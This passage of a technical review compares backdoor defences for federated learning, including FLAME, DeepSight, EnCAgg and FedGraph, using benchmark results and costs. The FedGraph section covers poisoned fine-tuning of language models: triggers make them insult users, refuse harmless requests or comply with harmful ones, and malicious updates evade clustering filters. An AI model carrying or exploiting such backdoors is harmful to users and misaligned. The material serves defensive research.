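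These results provide little evidence about false positives, which were the reason for relaxing the similarity assumption. The paper plots how many clients FLAC rejected in total but gives no false-positive rate. It also reports no attack success rate and does not compare FLAC with FLAME or DeepSight. The attacks in the paper cut accuracy sharply, whereas the backdoors in the Darmstadt tests often left it almost unchanged, so recovered accuracy does not show that FLAC would stop a stealthy backdoor.

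On a set of heartbeat recordings, accuracy was lower with FLAC (88.0%) than with the same defence without clipping (92.4%). Yuan and colleagues suspect that clipping removed contributions from honest clients.

FLAC also has more requirements for clients. They have to train with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. When Yuan and colleagues replaced Adam with ordinary gradient descent, average accuracy on the time-series data fell from 63.2% to 46.7%. Clients also have to take part regularly, because the server compares each model with the same client's model from three rounds earlier.

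### EnCAgg starts from clients the server already trusts

If a server knows that a few clients are honest, it doesn't have to use a group's size or density to guess whether the group is honest. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses at least two such clients as reference points, so it can work even when most clients are malicious.

The server reduces each update to two numbers, its positions along the two directions in which the updates vary most. It measures the distances between the trusted clients and picks a fairly short one as the radius for DBSCAN. If the two clients separated by that distance fall into a cluster, the server treats that cluster as the honest one. Otherwise it chooses the cluster nearest to them. It keeps only the cluster members within three radii of a trusted client, so malicious updates cannot form a chain leading away from the honest group.

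To avoid losing unusual honest clients, the server keeps the outliers for a second round of clustering. A small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of the honest cluster, which can connect the cluster to honest updates just outside it. The server discards these points before averaging. In a test on news recommendation, leaving out this network lowered performance by only about 0.1 points. Either there were few unusual clients to recover, or their gains don't show up in the average.

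Zhang and colleagues tested EnCAgg with 20 clients on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 50 clients on MIND, a set of news-reading records. On CIFAR-10 with 60% of clients malicious, accuracy was between 80.4% and 81.5% under three attacks, compared with 81.6% without an attack. With most of the other defences, accuracy fell below 21%. On MIND, EnCAgg's performance declined by less than three points even with 80% of clients malicious.

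All of these attacks were designed to ruin accuracy, not to plant a backdoor. A backdoor may need a much smaller change, which may not show up along the two directions the server examines. Zhang and colleagues did test an attacker whose updates stay close to honest ones in those two directions and deviate in the others. With 60% malicious clients, EnCAgg's accuracy was 94.7%, while no other defence exceeded 76.1%. But this attack also targeted accuracy, and their comparison did not include FLAME or DeepSight.

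The paper does not state how the data was divided among clients, so the results do not show how well the method copes with heterogeneity. The trusted clients have to represent the variety of honest data. If both trusted clients write about sport, the update from an honest client who writes about cooking may be too far from both of theirs, and the server would reject it, as a majority filter would. An attacker who takes over a trusted client can also determine which updates the server accepts as honest.

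### FedAMM looks for the honest cluster without trusted clients

FedAMM, a defense by Gai and colleagues, is meant to handle a malicious majority without trusted clients or clean data. It clusters the models with OPTICS, a relative of DBSCAN, and then compares the parameters that matter most and least to each client's model. Gai and colleagues observed that when malicious clients are in the majority, these "critical" parameters are more alike among malicious models than among honest ones. The server gives each model a similarity score, adds up the scores in each cluster and accepts the cluster with the lowest total.

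The FedAMM experiments used 100 clients, 40 of which took part in each round. With 80% of the participating clients malicious, the attack success rate was 1.1% on MNIST, 0.3% on Fashion-MNIST (a set of clothing images) and 5.5% on CIFAR-10. Unlike FLAME and DeepSight, FedAMM assumes that the attacker does not know which defence the server uses.

The published rule is flawed because it compares total scores, which also depend on cluster size. Suppose malicious models score 0.8 each and honest ones 0.3. With 32 malicious and eight honest models, the totals are 25.6 and 2.4, so the server accepts the honest cluster, which has the lower total. With four malicious and 36 honest models, the totals are 3.2 and 10.8, so it accepts the malicious cluster. Gai and colleagues report that FedAMM also works when few clients are malicious, so their code may use averages instead.

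Averages would not fully solve the problem. Gai and colleagues cite earlier work that found the reverse pattern, in which honest models had similar critical parameters and malicious ones did not. They present their own observation as specific to a malicious majority. If both findings are right, high similarity indicates honest clients in some rounds and malicious ones in others, so the server could use the score only if it were already known which side has the majority.

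## What independent benchmarks found

Most of the scores so far come from the designers of FLAME, DeepSight or rival defences. Other researchers have since tested one or both defences in new settings, with very different results. On CIFAR-10, for example, FLAME removed 11.5% of malicious updates in one study and 78% in another.

### BackFed: a shared test bed with a central server

In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) implemented 14 attacks and 17 defences in shared code. For CIFAR-10, they used 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and the server randomly selected ten clients each round. They divided the images among clients using a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.5, a standard way to give each client an uneven mix of classes. Lower values make the mix more uneven. Malicious clients used 20 of every 64 training examples for the backdoor.

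Each test started from a clean model with about 74% accuracy. The defence ran for 300 rounds without an attack and then 300 under attack. The table gives the attack success rate (%) over the last 30 of those rounds and the percentage of malicious updates that each filter caught. A3FL and IBA adapt the trigger to the current model, which breaks the assumption that a working backdoor needs a conspicuous change to the weights.

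| Attack | Success: no defence | Success: FLAME | Success: DeepSight | Caught: FLAME | Caught: DeepSight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | 58.2 | 84.2 | 68.2 | 11.5 | 10.4 |
| Split trigger | 37.8 | 49.6 | 24.3 | 35.6 | 16.6 |
| Edge-case | 46.6 | 58.0 | 49.7 | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| A3FL | 96.9 | 99.6 | 96.9 | 10.3 | 2.7 |
| IBA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 11.1 | 1.2 |

FLAME's filter did worse than chance. Against the fixed trigger, it caught 11.5% of the malicious updates, and 4.1% of the updates it removed were malicious. These figures imply that it removed about four of the ten updates per round, the most its majority rule allows. Removing four at random would have caught 40% of the malicious updates. In rounds with at least one malicious client, the filter raised the average malicious share from about 15% of all updates to about 22% of the accepted ones. The malicious updates must have been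 closer to the majority group than many honest ones were.

It is less certain that FLAME made the attack more successful than no defence would have. Dao and colleagues found that a low server learning rate, which shrinks the server's step each round, slows a backdoor down and makes it last longer. They set this rate to 0.1 for the defences that use a server learning rate. Without a defence, the fixed-trigger backdoor peaked at 70.5% and stayed above 50% for 263 rounds after the attack, whereas with the median-of-weights defence it peaked at 90.9% and lasted six rounds. Different server learning rates would produce this pattern, so the first two columns of the table may not isolate the effect of FLAME.

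IBA's trigger already worked on up to 60% of CIFAR-10 test images before the malicious clients began to poison their models, so even a filter that removed every malicious update would not have prevented those errors.

DeepSight did much better on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in 62 classes. Each of the 3,550 clients held one writer's characters, and 30 took part per round. DeepSight caught 93.7% of malicious updates in three of the five attacks, with a removal precision of 57% to 60%. FLAME caught 63% to 79% in the same three attacks, with a precision of 12% to 15%. Against IBA, DeepSight caught 31.4% and FLAME 1.3%.

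DeepSight probably improves because of how the labels are distributed among clients. Each writer's characters cover many of the 62 classes, while the uneven split of CIFAR-10 gives many honest clients images mostly from a few classes.

In rounds with no malicious clients, FLAME also rejected 39.3% of honest FEMNIST updates, and DeepSight rejected 25.6%. Main-task accuracy after training without an attack was 72.6% with FLAME, 73.7% with DeepSight and 74.8% with no defence. Dao and colleagues do not report attack success rates for either defence on FEMNIST, and their Reddit experiment covers only an undefended model.

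The paper also does not state whether FLAME's clipping and noise were active, so its results are stronger evidence about the filter than about the complete defence. It names a version of Multi-Krum as the best detector, but that version received the true number of malicious updates in each round, information that FLAME and DeepSight did not have.

### BackDFL: each client filters its neighbours

*BackDFL* removes the central server. Clients exchange models with their neighbours in a network, and each client computes its own next model:

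W_next = α · W_own + (1 − α) · AGG(neighbours' models)

Here AGG is the defence, which filters and averages the models the client receives, and α is 0.5. The main tests used 20 clients with ten neighbours each. Three clients were malicious and used a quarter of their data for the backdoor. The attack ran from round 30 to round 60.

The next table covers CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of traffic signs in 43 classes, with data divided either evenly or with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. Each cell gives the highest attack success rate and then the lowest main-task accuracy among honest clients, in percent. The Neurotoxin attack plants a backdoor that honest training does not soon erase.

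| Attack and defence | CIFAR-10, even | CIFAR-10, uneven | Traffic signs, even | Traffic signs, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin, FLAME | 14.8 / 84.5 | 23.9 / 77.5 | 10.6 / 93.2 | 6.4 / 93.0 |
| Neurotoxin, DeepSight | 15.5 / 81.0 | 22.3 / 75.7 | 29.5 / 93.4 | 27.7 / 88.4 |
| A3FL, FLAME | 40.0 / 83.8 | 43.6 / 76.2 | 4.7 / 94.4 | 36.4 / 93.5 |
| A3FL, DeepSight | 22.1 / 80.8 | 38.6 / 74.7 | 56.0 / 94.2 | 77.4 / 86.7 |
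| IBA, FLAME | 87.4 / 84.8 | 88.2 / 76.2 | 10.0 / 93.4 | 67.9 / 93.7 |
| IBA, DeepSight | 67.7 / 81.0 | 78.2 / 74.4 | 49.7 / 93.5 | 55.4 / 89.5 |

The paper reports a mean attack success rate of 34.1% for FLAME, but the 12 FLAME results in its table average 36.2%. At 36.2%, FLAME ranks second among the 13 defences instead of first, behind ABALANCE (34.7%), which the same paper introduces. DeepSight's reported mean of 45.0% matches the table.

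IBA broke every defence on CIFAR-10, even with evenly divided data. Its lowest success rate there was 67.7%, against DeepSight. DeepSight also had the lowest accuracy of all 13 defences on evenly divided CIFAR-10, about 81% under each attack. With uneven data, UBAR always had the lowest accuracy, but it was designed for training without a server.

A separate test compared federated learning with and without a server, using Neurotoxin on smartphone movement data with 15% of clients malicious. With a server, FLAME and two other defences kept the attack success rate between about 16% and 21%, and the backdoor did not last. Without a server, the rate rose and the backdoor lasted longer, especially in larger networks. DeepSight let a lasting backdoor through even with a server, and the attack success rate against it approached 100% without one.

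With only three malicious clients, every group of ten neighbours in the main table's tests had an honest majority, so losing that majority cannot explain the results. At higher malicious shares, a client's neighbours can lack an honest majority even when most of the network is honest. If eight of the 20 clients are malicious and the network is random, an honest client has a 39% chance that at least five of its ten neighbours are malicious, which leaves its filter without an honest majority. In a test on traffic signs, FLAME and two other strong defences deteriorated sharply once the malicious share passed 33%.

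Clients also lose the common starting point that makes updates comparable. In *BackDFL*, clients start with different models, so the difference between two clients' models also includes how far apart they already were. Once a backdoor has spread to a client's own model, backdoored models from its neighbours look more normal by comparison.

Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026), in *Your Neighbors Know*, add that a client's own data biases its view, which weakens clustering further. Their defence, ARGUS, therefore has several neighbours of a suspect client try to reconstruct a trigger from its model, and they reject the model only if enough of the reconstructions agree. Against visible patch triggers, ARGUS cut the attack success rate from over 70% to below 7%.

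*BackDFL* lists FLAME among methods that act both before and after averaging, which suggests that the benchmark included FLAME's noise step as well as its clustering. It lists DeepSight only among the methods that act before averaging.

### FedGraph: fine-tuning language models

*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested FLAME on LLaMA2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, three language models with about seven billion weights each. Ten clients fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. All ten took part in every round, and up to four were malicious, with half of their data poisoned. The data split was uneven, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9.

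The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over five attacks. The trigger makes the model insult the user in the first task and refuse harmless requests in the second. FreqFed is another defence that clusters with HDBSCAN, but it first converts the weights into frequency components.

| Task and model | No defence | FLAME | FreqFed | FedGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults, LLaMA2 | 68.1 | 73.8 | 72.5 | 0 |
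| Insults, Qwen2.5 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 33.3 | 0.4 |
| Insults, Mistral | 23.8 | 17.2 | 23.7 | 1.5 |
| Refusals, LLaMA2 | 61.3 | 59.5 | 60.4 | 6.6 |
| Refusals, Qwen2.5 | 56.1 | 54.6 | 55.4 | 2.0 |
| Refusals, Mistral | 31.9 | 26.2 | 29.5 | 0.9 |

FLAME and FreqFed made little difference. In the insult task on LLaMA2, FLAME's five detection rates ranged from 7.5% to 31.3% of malicious updates and averaged 19.0%. The paper reports an average of 15.94%, which leaves out one of the five. FLAME also rejected 49.5% of honest updates. At these rates, with four malicious and six honest clients, it removed about 0.8 malicious and three honest updates per round, which raised the malicious share of updates from 40% to about 52%.

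The study also included a jailbreak task, in which the trigger is meant to make the model answer harmful requests. The undefended LLaMA2 model complied with 40% to 47% of these requests without the trigger and 43% to 57% with it. The attack had mostly weakened the model's refusals in general, so the results provide little evidence about backdoors.

Chen and colleagues say FLAME failed because malicious updates are more similar to each other than honest ones are, an assumption also built into FLAC. The four malicious updates can therefore group together and need only two honest updates to reach the six that FLAME's majority rule requires.

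FedGraph keeps FLAME's HDBSCAN settings but clusters different data. The server links two clients if the cosine similarity of their updates exceeds 0.8. It then describes each client with three numbers: how many links it has, how often it lies on the shortest paths between other clients, and how close it is to the rest of the network.

This gives honest clients similar descriptions because their updates are all scattered. In one example, none of the six honest clients had a link, so all had the description (0, 0, 0). The malicious clients each had three links, and their descriptions were close to (3, 0, 0.34). HDBSCAN therefore received six identical points for the honest clients, even though their updates were far apart.

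On average, FedGraph caught 95.5% of malicious updates in the insult task on LLaMA2 and rejected 2.3% of honest ones. Chen and colleagues then varied the density setting, min_samples, which FLAME and FedGraph both set to 1.

| min_samples | Malicious updates caught | Honest updates rejected | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5% | 2.3% | 0% |
| 2 | 96.0% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 93.0% | 4.7% | 0.4% |
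| 4 | 89.5% | 5.3% | 6.8% |

Chen and colleagues describe a gradual decline, but a value of 2 worked as well as 1, and most of the increase at 4 came from a single attack with a 25.8% success rate. The test supports low values for FedGraph but provides little evidence about FLAME, which clusters the updates themselves, because honest clients' updates are not nearly identical.

FedGraph's detection also depends on there being more than one malicious client. With only one, it caught 30% to 40% of the malicious updates. The backdoor's success rate was at most 1% in that case, but one client was often too weak to plant it even without a defence. With three malicious clients, one attack succeeded on 34.0% of trigger inputs with FedGraph and 30.9% without a defence.

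Chen and colleagues leave unclear how much of FLAME they used in their main comparison. They describe all three of its steps but later write that it relies solely on clustering. When they tested its noise step separately, the attacks still succeeded on 47% to 87% of trigger inputs. Much more noise stopped every attack but reduced the model's output to gibberish.

The study's measurements of main-task performance are hard to use. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, was about 256,000 without a defence, 101,000 with FLAME and 353 with FedGraph. Working models of this size usually score in the single or low double digits on ordinary text, so either the models or the measurement had a serious problem.

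DeepSight was not part of the comparison and would need changes to work here. The LLaMA2 set-up trains 16,777,216 weights, exactly the number LoRA adds for two attention matrices in each of the model's 32 layers. If these are the weights being trained, the output layer would stay fixed and all its update energies would be zero, so DeepSight could not calculate the NEUPs or compare the biases.

### Distributed backdoors and unequal numbers of attackers

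FLAME and DeepSight were both tested by their designers against the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), which divides a trigger among several clients. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) argue in *SoK* that researchers studying this attack have confused the effect of dividing the trigger with the effect of having more attackers. The original experiment compared four clients that each had one piece of the trigger with a single client that had the whole trigger. None of the 19 studies they reviewed tested the same number of attackers with the whole trigger each.

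Lian and colleagues used 875 training runs to compare the effects of adding attackers and of dividing the trigger among the same attackers. Adding attackers raised the attack success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. Dividing the trigger changed it by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when the divided and undivided triggers had the same tuning budget. Whether the rate rose or fell depended partly on how far apart the pieces were.

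Lian and colleagues examined 15 papers that used DBA as a test, including those on FLAME and DeepSight. Neither of these two reports how many clients ran the attack, whether they took part in every round or whether they scaled their updates, which affects how to read the defences' results. Neither tests whether a single piece of the trigger activates the backdoor, although a model trained on pieces often responds to one piece almost as strongly as to the whole.

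Lian and colleagues also tested FLAME, using 100 clients, four of them malicious, and selecting ten at random each round. They used a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 and attacked for 200 rounds. The table gives percentages, and its accuracy figures come from the runs with the whole trigger.

| Dataset | Attack success: whole trigger | Attack success: divided trigger | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
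| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.1 | 99.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.7 | 0.8 | 87.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 27.7 | 8.8 | 81.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the same attackers succeeded about three times as often against FLAME when they all used the whole trigger as when they divided it among themselves, as in DBA. A low attack success rate under DBA may therefore overstate how well a defence would handle the same attackers using the whole trigger. Without a defence, both attacks succeeded on about 87% of inputs containing the trigger, so FLAME reduced the success rate considerably in both cases. Accuracy with FLAME was about four points lower than in comparable undefended runs.

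### Why the scores conflict

The results from Dao and colleagues and from Lian and colleagues seem to conflict, even though both studies used CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 100 clients with ten chosen at random each round, and the same Dirichlet parameter.

| | Dao and colleagues, fixed trigger | Lian and colleagues, whole trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious clients among 100 | 10 | 4 |
| Poisoned examples in a batch of 64 | 20 | 5 |
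| Attack success without a defence | 58.2% | 87.0% |
| Attack success with FLAME | 84.2% | 27.7% |
| Malicious updates that FLAME removed | 11.5% | 78.2% |

A difference in how long the malicious clients trained may help explain the results. In the tests by Lian and colleagues, they made six passes over their data per round, while honest clients made two. Longer training can strengthen a backdoor and also make the update easier to detect, in line with the first premise of the attacker's dilemma. That would explain both the higher success rate without a defence and the higher removal rate. But the two studies also differ in their triggers, code and starting models, so this is a guess.

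*BackDFL* shows how much such details can matter within a single study. On unevenly divided traffic-sign data, A3FL's attack success rate against FLAME was 10.2% when clients made one pass over their data per round, 36.4% with five passes and 47.8% with ten. Increasing only the number of examples per training step from 16 to 64 lowered the rate from 51.3% to 10.4% with FLAME, but only from 61.2% to 51.0% without a defence.

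Results also depend on how long the attack lasts and when its success is measured. FLAME kept A3FL's success rate on the traffic signs at 7% or less when the attack lasted only six rounds, but the 36.4% in the main table comes from an attack of about 30 rounds. Many of DeepSight's original tests ran for 10 or 20 rounds, while the attacks in *BackFed* lasted 300. *BackDFL* also reports the highest rate that any honest client reached, which is naturally higher than the average over the last 30 rounds that Dao and colleagues use.

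Coding errors can move scores in either direction. Dao and colleagues found that the published code for 3DFed, an attack, miscalculates cluster distances for DeepSight, which made DeepSight much worse at detecting malicious updates. They also found a bug in A3FL's official code that made that attack look stronger than it was. Lian and colleagues had to repeat all their CIFAR-10 defence tests because their first version passed batch-normalisation statistics through the defences. A user had raised the same concern about an unofficial version of FLAME.

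FLAME's mean attack success rate of 36.2% in *BackDFL* hides large differences between tests, with five results below 15% and three above 65%. The rate was at most 10.6% on the evenly divided traffic signs but reached 88.2% on CIFAR-10, so the mean is a poor guide for an operator whose system resembles either one.

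## Privacy and computing cost of inspecting every update

FLAME and DeepSight both need to see every client's update, which partly defeats the purpose of federated learning, because an update carries information about the data that produced it. Nguyen and colleagues write that an attacker can try to infer from a model whether a particular example was in the training data, what properties the data had, and what share of it belonged to each class. The server is in the best position to do this because it receives each client's model separately and knows who sent it, while the other participants see only the average.

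DeepSight's filter makes such inferences itself, since it estimates how varied each client's labels are and groups clients with similar data. Rieger and colleagues considered using published inference attacks as filters but rejected them, partly because some need training data on the server and another trains a separate model for each label, which is impractical when the labels are 50,000 words. DeepSight's measures need neither training data on the server nor a model per label, so a curious server operator could also use them to profile clients.

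### What secure aggregation hides

Secure aggregation lets a server learn the sum of the clients' updates without learning any single one. It does this partly by adding random masks that cancel out. Suppose two clients have the numbers 3 and 4. They agree on a random number, say 50, which the first adds and the second subtracts. The server receives 53 and −46, which reveal nothing useful separately but add up to 7.

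Plain averaging needs only the sum of the updates. A filter also needs the differences between them, which the masks hide. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning With Backdoor Resilience* (Yordanov, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, describes a partial solution called RoFL, in which clients prove cryptographically that their masked updates stay within a length limit. This makes a form of clipping compatible with secure aggregation, but it does not help the server tell a malicious direction from an honest one.

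### Counting the work

For n clients, FLAME compares n(n − 1)/2 pairs of updates. Doubling the clients from 100 to 200 raises the number of comparisons about fourfold, from 4,950 to 19,900. Each comparison of two vectors with p entries takes about p multiplications. For the text model, which has 20 million weights, comparing the updates from 100 clients takes about 99 billion multiplications.

This computation is manageable if the server can read the updates, since a modern graphics card performs trillions of operations per second. The updates take up about 8 GB at four bytes per weight. Clustering takes much less computation because it uses only the 4,950 distances, however large the model is.

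DeepSight's cosine comparison covers only the output biases, about 50,000 numbers per client on the text task, which cuts the multiplications by a factor of 400. Rieger and colleagues report that calculating the pairwise distances took less than a second. The whole defence took 6.02 minutes per round, and calculating the DDifs took 5.7 of those minutes. For the DDifs, the server runs every client's model on 20,000 random inputs with each of three seeds, which amounts to six million predictions for 100 clients.

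The computation needed for the DDifs grows in proportion to the number of clients. The calculations for different clients and seeds are independent, so Rieger and colleagues estimate that running them in parallel could make this step 300 times faster. This would require hardware that can run 300 calculations at once, and the other steps would still take about 20 seconds.

### Private FLAME

Nguyen and colleagues also designed a version of FLAME that filters updates without showing them to any server. It uses secure two-party computation, in which two servers jointly calculate a result from data that neither can read. A round works as follows:

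1. Each client splits every weight into two random-looking numbers, called shares, that add up to the weight. To hide a 7, for example, it might send 52 to server A and −45 to server B.
2. The servers use the shares to calculate the cosine distances between all pairs of clients, without reconstructing any weight.
3. They cluster the hidden distances with DBSCAN, using a binary search to find a suitable radius.
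4. They clip and average the accepted models, still in shares, and produce the new global model.

Adding hidden numbers is cheap because each server just adds its own shares. Multiplying them is harder. If x = x_A + x_B and y = y_A + y_B, then

x · y = x_A y_A + x_A y_B + x_B y_A + x_B y_B

Each of the two middle terms combines a share from server A with a share from server B, so the servers have to exchange messages. Computing the cosine distances requires billions of such multiplications.

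The private version of FLAME replaces HDBSCAN with DBSCAN because building HDBSCAN's spanning tree on hidden data takes a lot of computation. For a given radius, DBSCAN mainly has to check which distances fall below it. The change reduced accuracy only slightly, and on CIFAR-10 the private version filtered better than the standard one. If standard FLAME accepts the first majority of updates to link together, an exact search for the smallest radius that links a majority should accept the same updates. The difference on CIFAR-10 therefore suggests that the search was approximate or that the two runs differed in some other way.

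For the text model with 100 clients, the servers needed 22,081.65 seconds (about six hours) per round, over a fast connection of 10 gigabits per second with a delay of 0.2 milliseconds. Across the tests, the private version was up to three orders of magnitude slower than the standard one. Each client's data traffic also tripled, because the client uploaded two shares instead of one model and all the numbers took 64 bits instead of 32. For the text model, traffic per client rose from about 160 MB to 480 MB per round.

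Nguyen and colleagues consider six hours per round acceptable because phones are often offline and the server has to wait for them anyway. That may be true for a model that needs few rounds, but the text model in DeepSight's tests had trained for 5,000 rounds before the attack began. At six hours each, those rounds would take about three and a half years.

Privacy also depends on the two servers not colluding, since anyone who holds both shares can add them to recover the client's model. An operator therefore needs a second organisation that clients trust to stay independent.

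### Protection against servers that cheat

Private FLAME is designed for servers that follow the protocol but may try to learn private data. Yordanov used SPDZ2k to build a version that also protects against servers that deviate from the protocol. Each hidden value x comes with a hidden tag, m = αx, where α is a secret key hidden from every server. A server that changes its share of x also has to change the tag to match, which requires guessing α. With Yordanov's settings, the chance of a correct guess is about one in 2⁶⁴. The protection holds even if all but one of the servers deviate.

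The servers also generate FLAME's noise jointly. The protocol works with whole numbers, so Yordanov approximates a normal distribution by adding 12 uniform random numbers. If each lies between 0 and 1, the sum has a mean of 6 and a variance of 1, and subtracting 6 centres it on zero. Yordanov leaves a formal privacy analysis of this noise to future work.

The tests ran on a single laptop that simulated a connection of 10 gigabits per second with a round-trip delay of one millisecond. The table shows the results for models with 100,000 weights.

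| Clients | Total time | Time for cosine step | Total data sent | Data for cosine step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.4 s | 1.5 s | 385 MB | 320 MB |
| 20 | 13.9 s | 6.7 s | 1,401 MB | 1,280 MB |
| 40 | 38.7 s | 27.0 s | 5,355 MB | 5,121 MB |
| 50 | 55.0 s | 41.1 s | 8,289 MB | 8,002 MB |

Doubling the number of clients roughly quadruples the resources needed for the cosine step. With 50 clients, this step accounts for about three quarters of the time and 97% of the data, while clipping takes less than a second and DBSCAN a twentieth of a second. For comparison, AlphaFL, a secure averaging system that checks the lengths of updates but does not cluster them, took 8.8 seconds and sent 146 MB with 40 clients.

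Part of this overhead looks avoidable. In every row, the data sent in the cosine step matches 32 bytes per weight for n² comparisons, so the code seems to compare each pair of clients twice and each client with itself. Comparing each pair once would take n(n − 1)/2 comparisons and cut the traffic by about half.

Even so, the method would struggle with large models. Scaling up the 50-client result to 100 clients and 20 million weights gives about nine hours for the cosine step alone, or somewhat under five without the duplicate comparisons. The full running time would be longer because the measurements leave out all preprocessing except noise generation. During preprocessing, the servers prepare the random numbers that they later use up in secure multiplications, and Yordanov describes this as the resource-intensive part of the protocol.

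Yordanov measured speed and data traffic but did not test whether the filter still catches malicious updates, relying instead on FLAME's published results. Those results may not apply to Yordanov's filter. Yordanov sets DBSCAN's "minimum points" to n/2 + 1 and calls this the minimum cluster size, but in standard DBSCAN it is the minimum number of points that must lie within the radius of a single point. If the code uses the standard meaning, an honest group that spreads out gradually could be rejected even though FLAME would accept it. The thesis also gives no method for choosing the radius.

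### Revealing some values to save time

Yordanov also tested a "leaky" version, which reveals the length of every update and the cosine distance between every pair. The servers can then find the median length and run DBSCAN on the revealed values. With 50 clients, this reduced the time from 55.0 to 53.1 seconds and the data sent by 2%. The savings are small because the servers still have to calculate the cosine distances on hidden data before revealing them.

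The leak is much larger than the savings. The length of each update and the angles between them determine the dot product of every pair:

uᵢ · uⱼ = ‖uᵢ‖ ‖uⱼ‖ (1 − dᵢⱼ)

Here dᵢⱼ is the cosine distance. From these products, a server can reconstruct the relative positions of all the updates and infer which clients probably have similar data. If the server also cooperates with one of the clients, it knows that client's full update and can calculate how far every other update extends in the same direction.

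Yordanov concludes that the leaky version is not worth the loss of privacy. That could change if the cosine step used far fewer resources, such as by comparing only some pairs of clients or some layers. Without the cosine step, the leaky version would send 108 MB with 50 clients, and the fully private version would send 287 MB.

DeepSight compares far fewer numbers than FLAME, but its DDifs would be a bigger obstacle to hiding the models from the server. If a prediction takes one multiplication per weight, six million predictions with the text model need about 1,200 times as many multiplications as FLAME's cosine distances. The server can compute the DDifs in only a few minutes when it can read the models, but computing them on hidden models would probably be impractical.

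A server could instead do the comparisons inside trusted hardware, a protected part of a processor that the server's operator cannot read. Yordanov suggests doing this for the cosine step and using secure computation for the rest. Clients would then have to trust the hardware and its manufacturer.

### SRFed compares each client with the global model

Lu (2026), in *SRFed*, avoids pairwise comparisons and needs only one server. Clients encrypt their models with functional encryption, in which a special key lets the server learn one chosen result about the encrypted data without decrypting the rest. Here the result is the projection of each layer of the client's model, W, onto the same layer of the global model, G:

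V = (W · G) / ‖G‖

The server gets one number per layer for each client. It groups the clients by these numbers using k-means and rejects the group whose members are least alike. All the clients, including the rejected ones, then supply partial keys, which the server combines to decrypt the sum of the accepted models. With 100 clients, the server makes 100 comparisons with the global model instead of comparing 4,950 pairs of clients.

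The server still learns all the projections in readable form, so it can see which clients produce similar ones. It also learns the average model. In every round but the last, clients disguise their weights by adding the same small number to all of them, but this hides little because the number must be much smaller than a typical weight to avoid disturbing the filter. The design also assumes that the server follows the protocol. The server chooses which clients' models to add up, and if it chose only one client, it would learn that client's model almost exactly.

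A few numbers per client reveal much less than a full update, but they also give the filter less information. The client's model W is the global model G plus the client's update U, so the projection equals ‖G‖ + (U · G)/‖G‖ and leaves out any part of the update at right angles to G. If a layer of the global model is (10, 0), the updates (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1) both give a projection of 10.1, although they point in almost opposite directions. In a layer with many thousands of weights, most of an update can lie at right angles to G, and a backdoor in that part would not show up in the layer's projection.

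SRFed also rejects one group in every round, even when nobody attacks. Lu still reported 98.9% accuracy on MNIST without an attack, but MNIST is easy enough that losing some clients may not matter much.

Lu tested SRFed with 20 clients against added random noise and against label flipping, in which malicious clients relabel all their images of one class as another. When half of the clients flipped labels and the MNIST data was divided very unevenly among clients, the model trained with SRFed still recognised 70% of the images of the affected digit, while models trained with the other defences recognised almost none. Lu did not test backdoors with a trigger or compare SRFed with FLAME or DeepSight.

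In SRFed, a client took 28 seconds to encrypt the small MNIST model, and aggregation took about five and a half minutes per round. The whole training run took 28.7 hours of computing and communication, compared with 67.7 hours for ShieldFL, an earlier defence that compares encrypted updates. These totals appear to sum the work of all 20 clients, so training would finish sooner if the clients worked in parallel.
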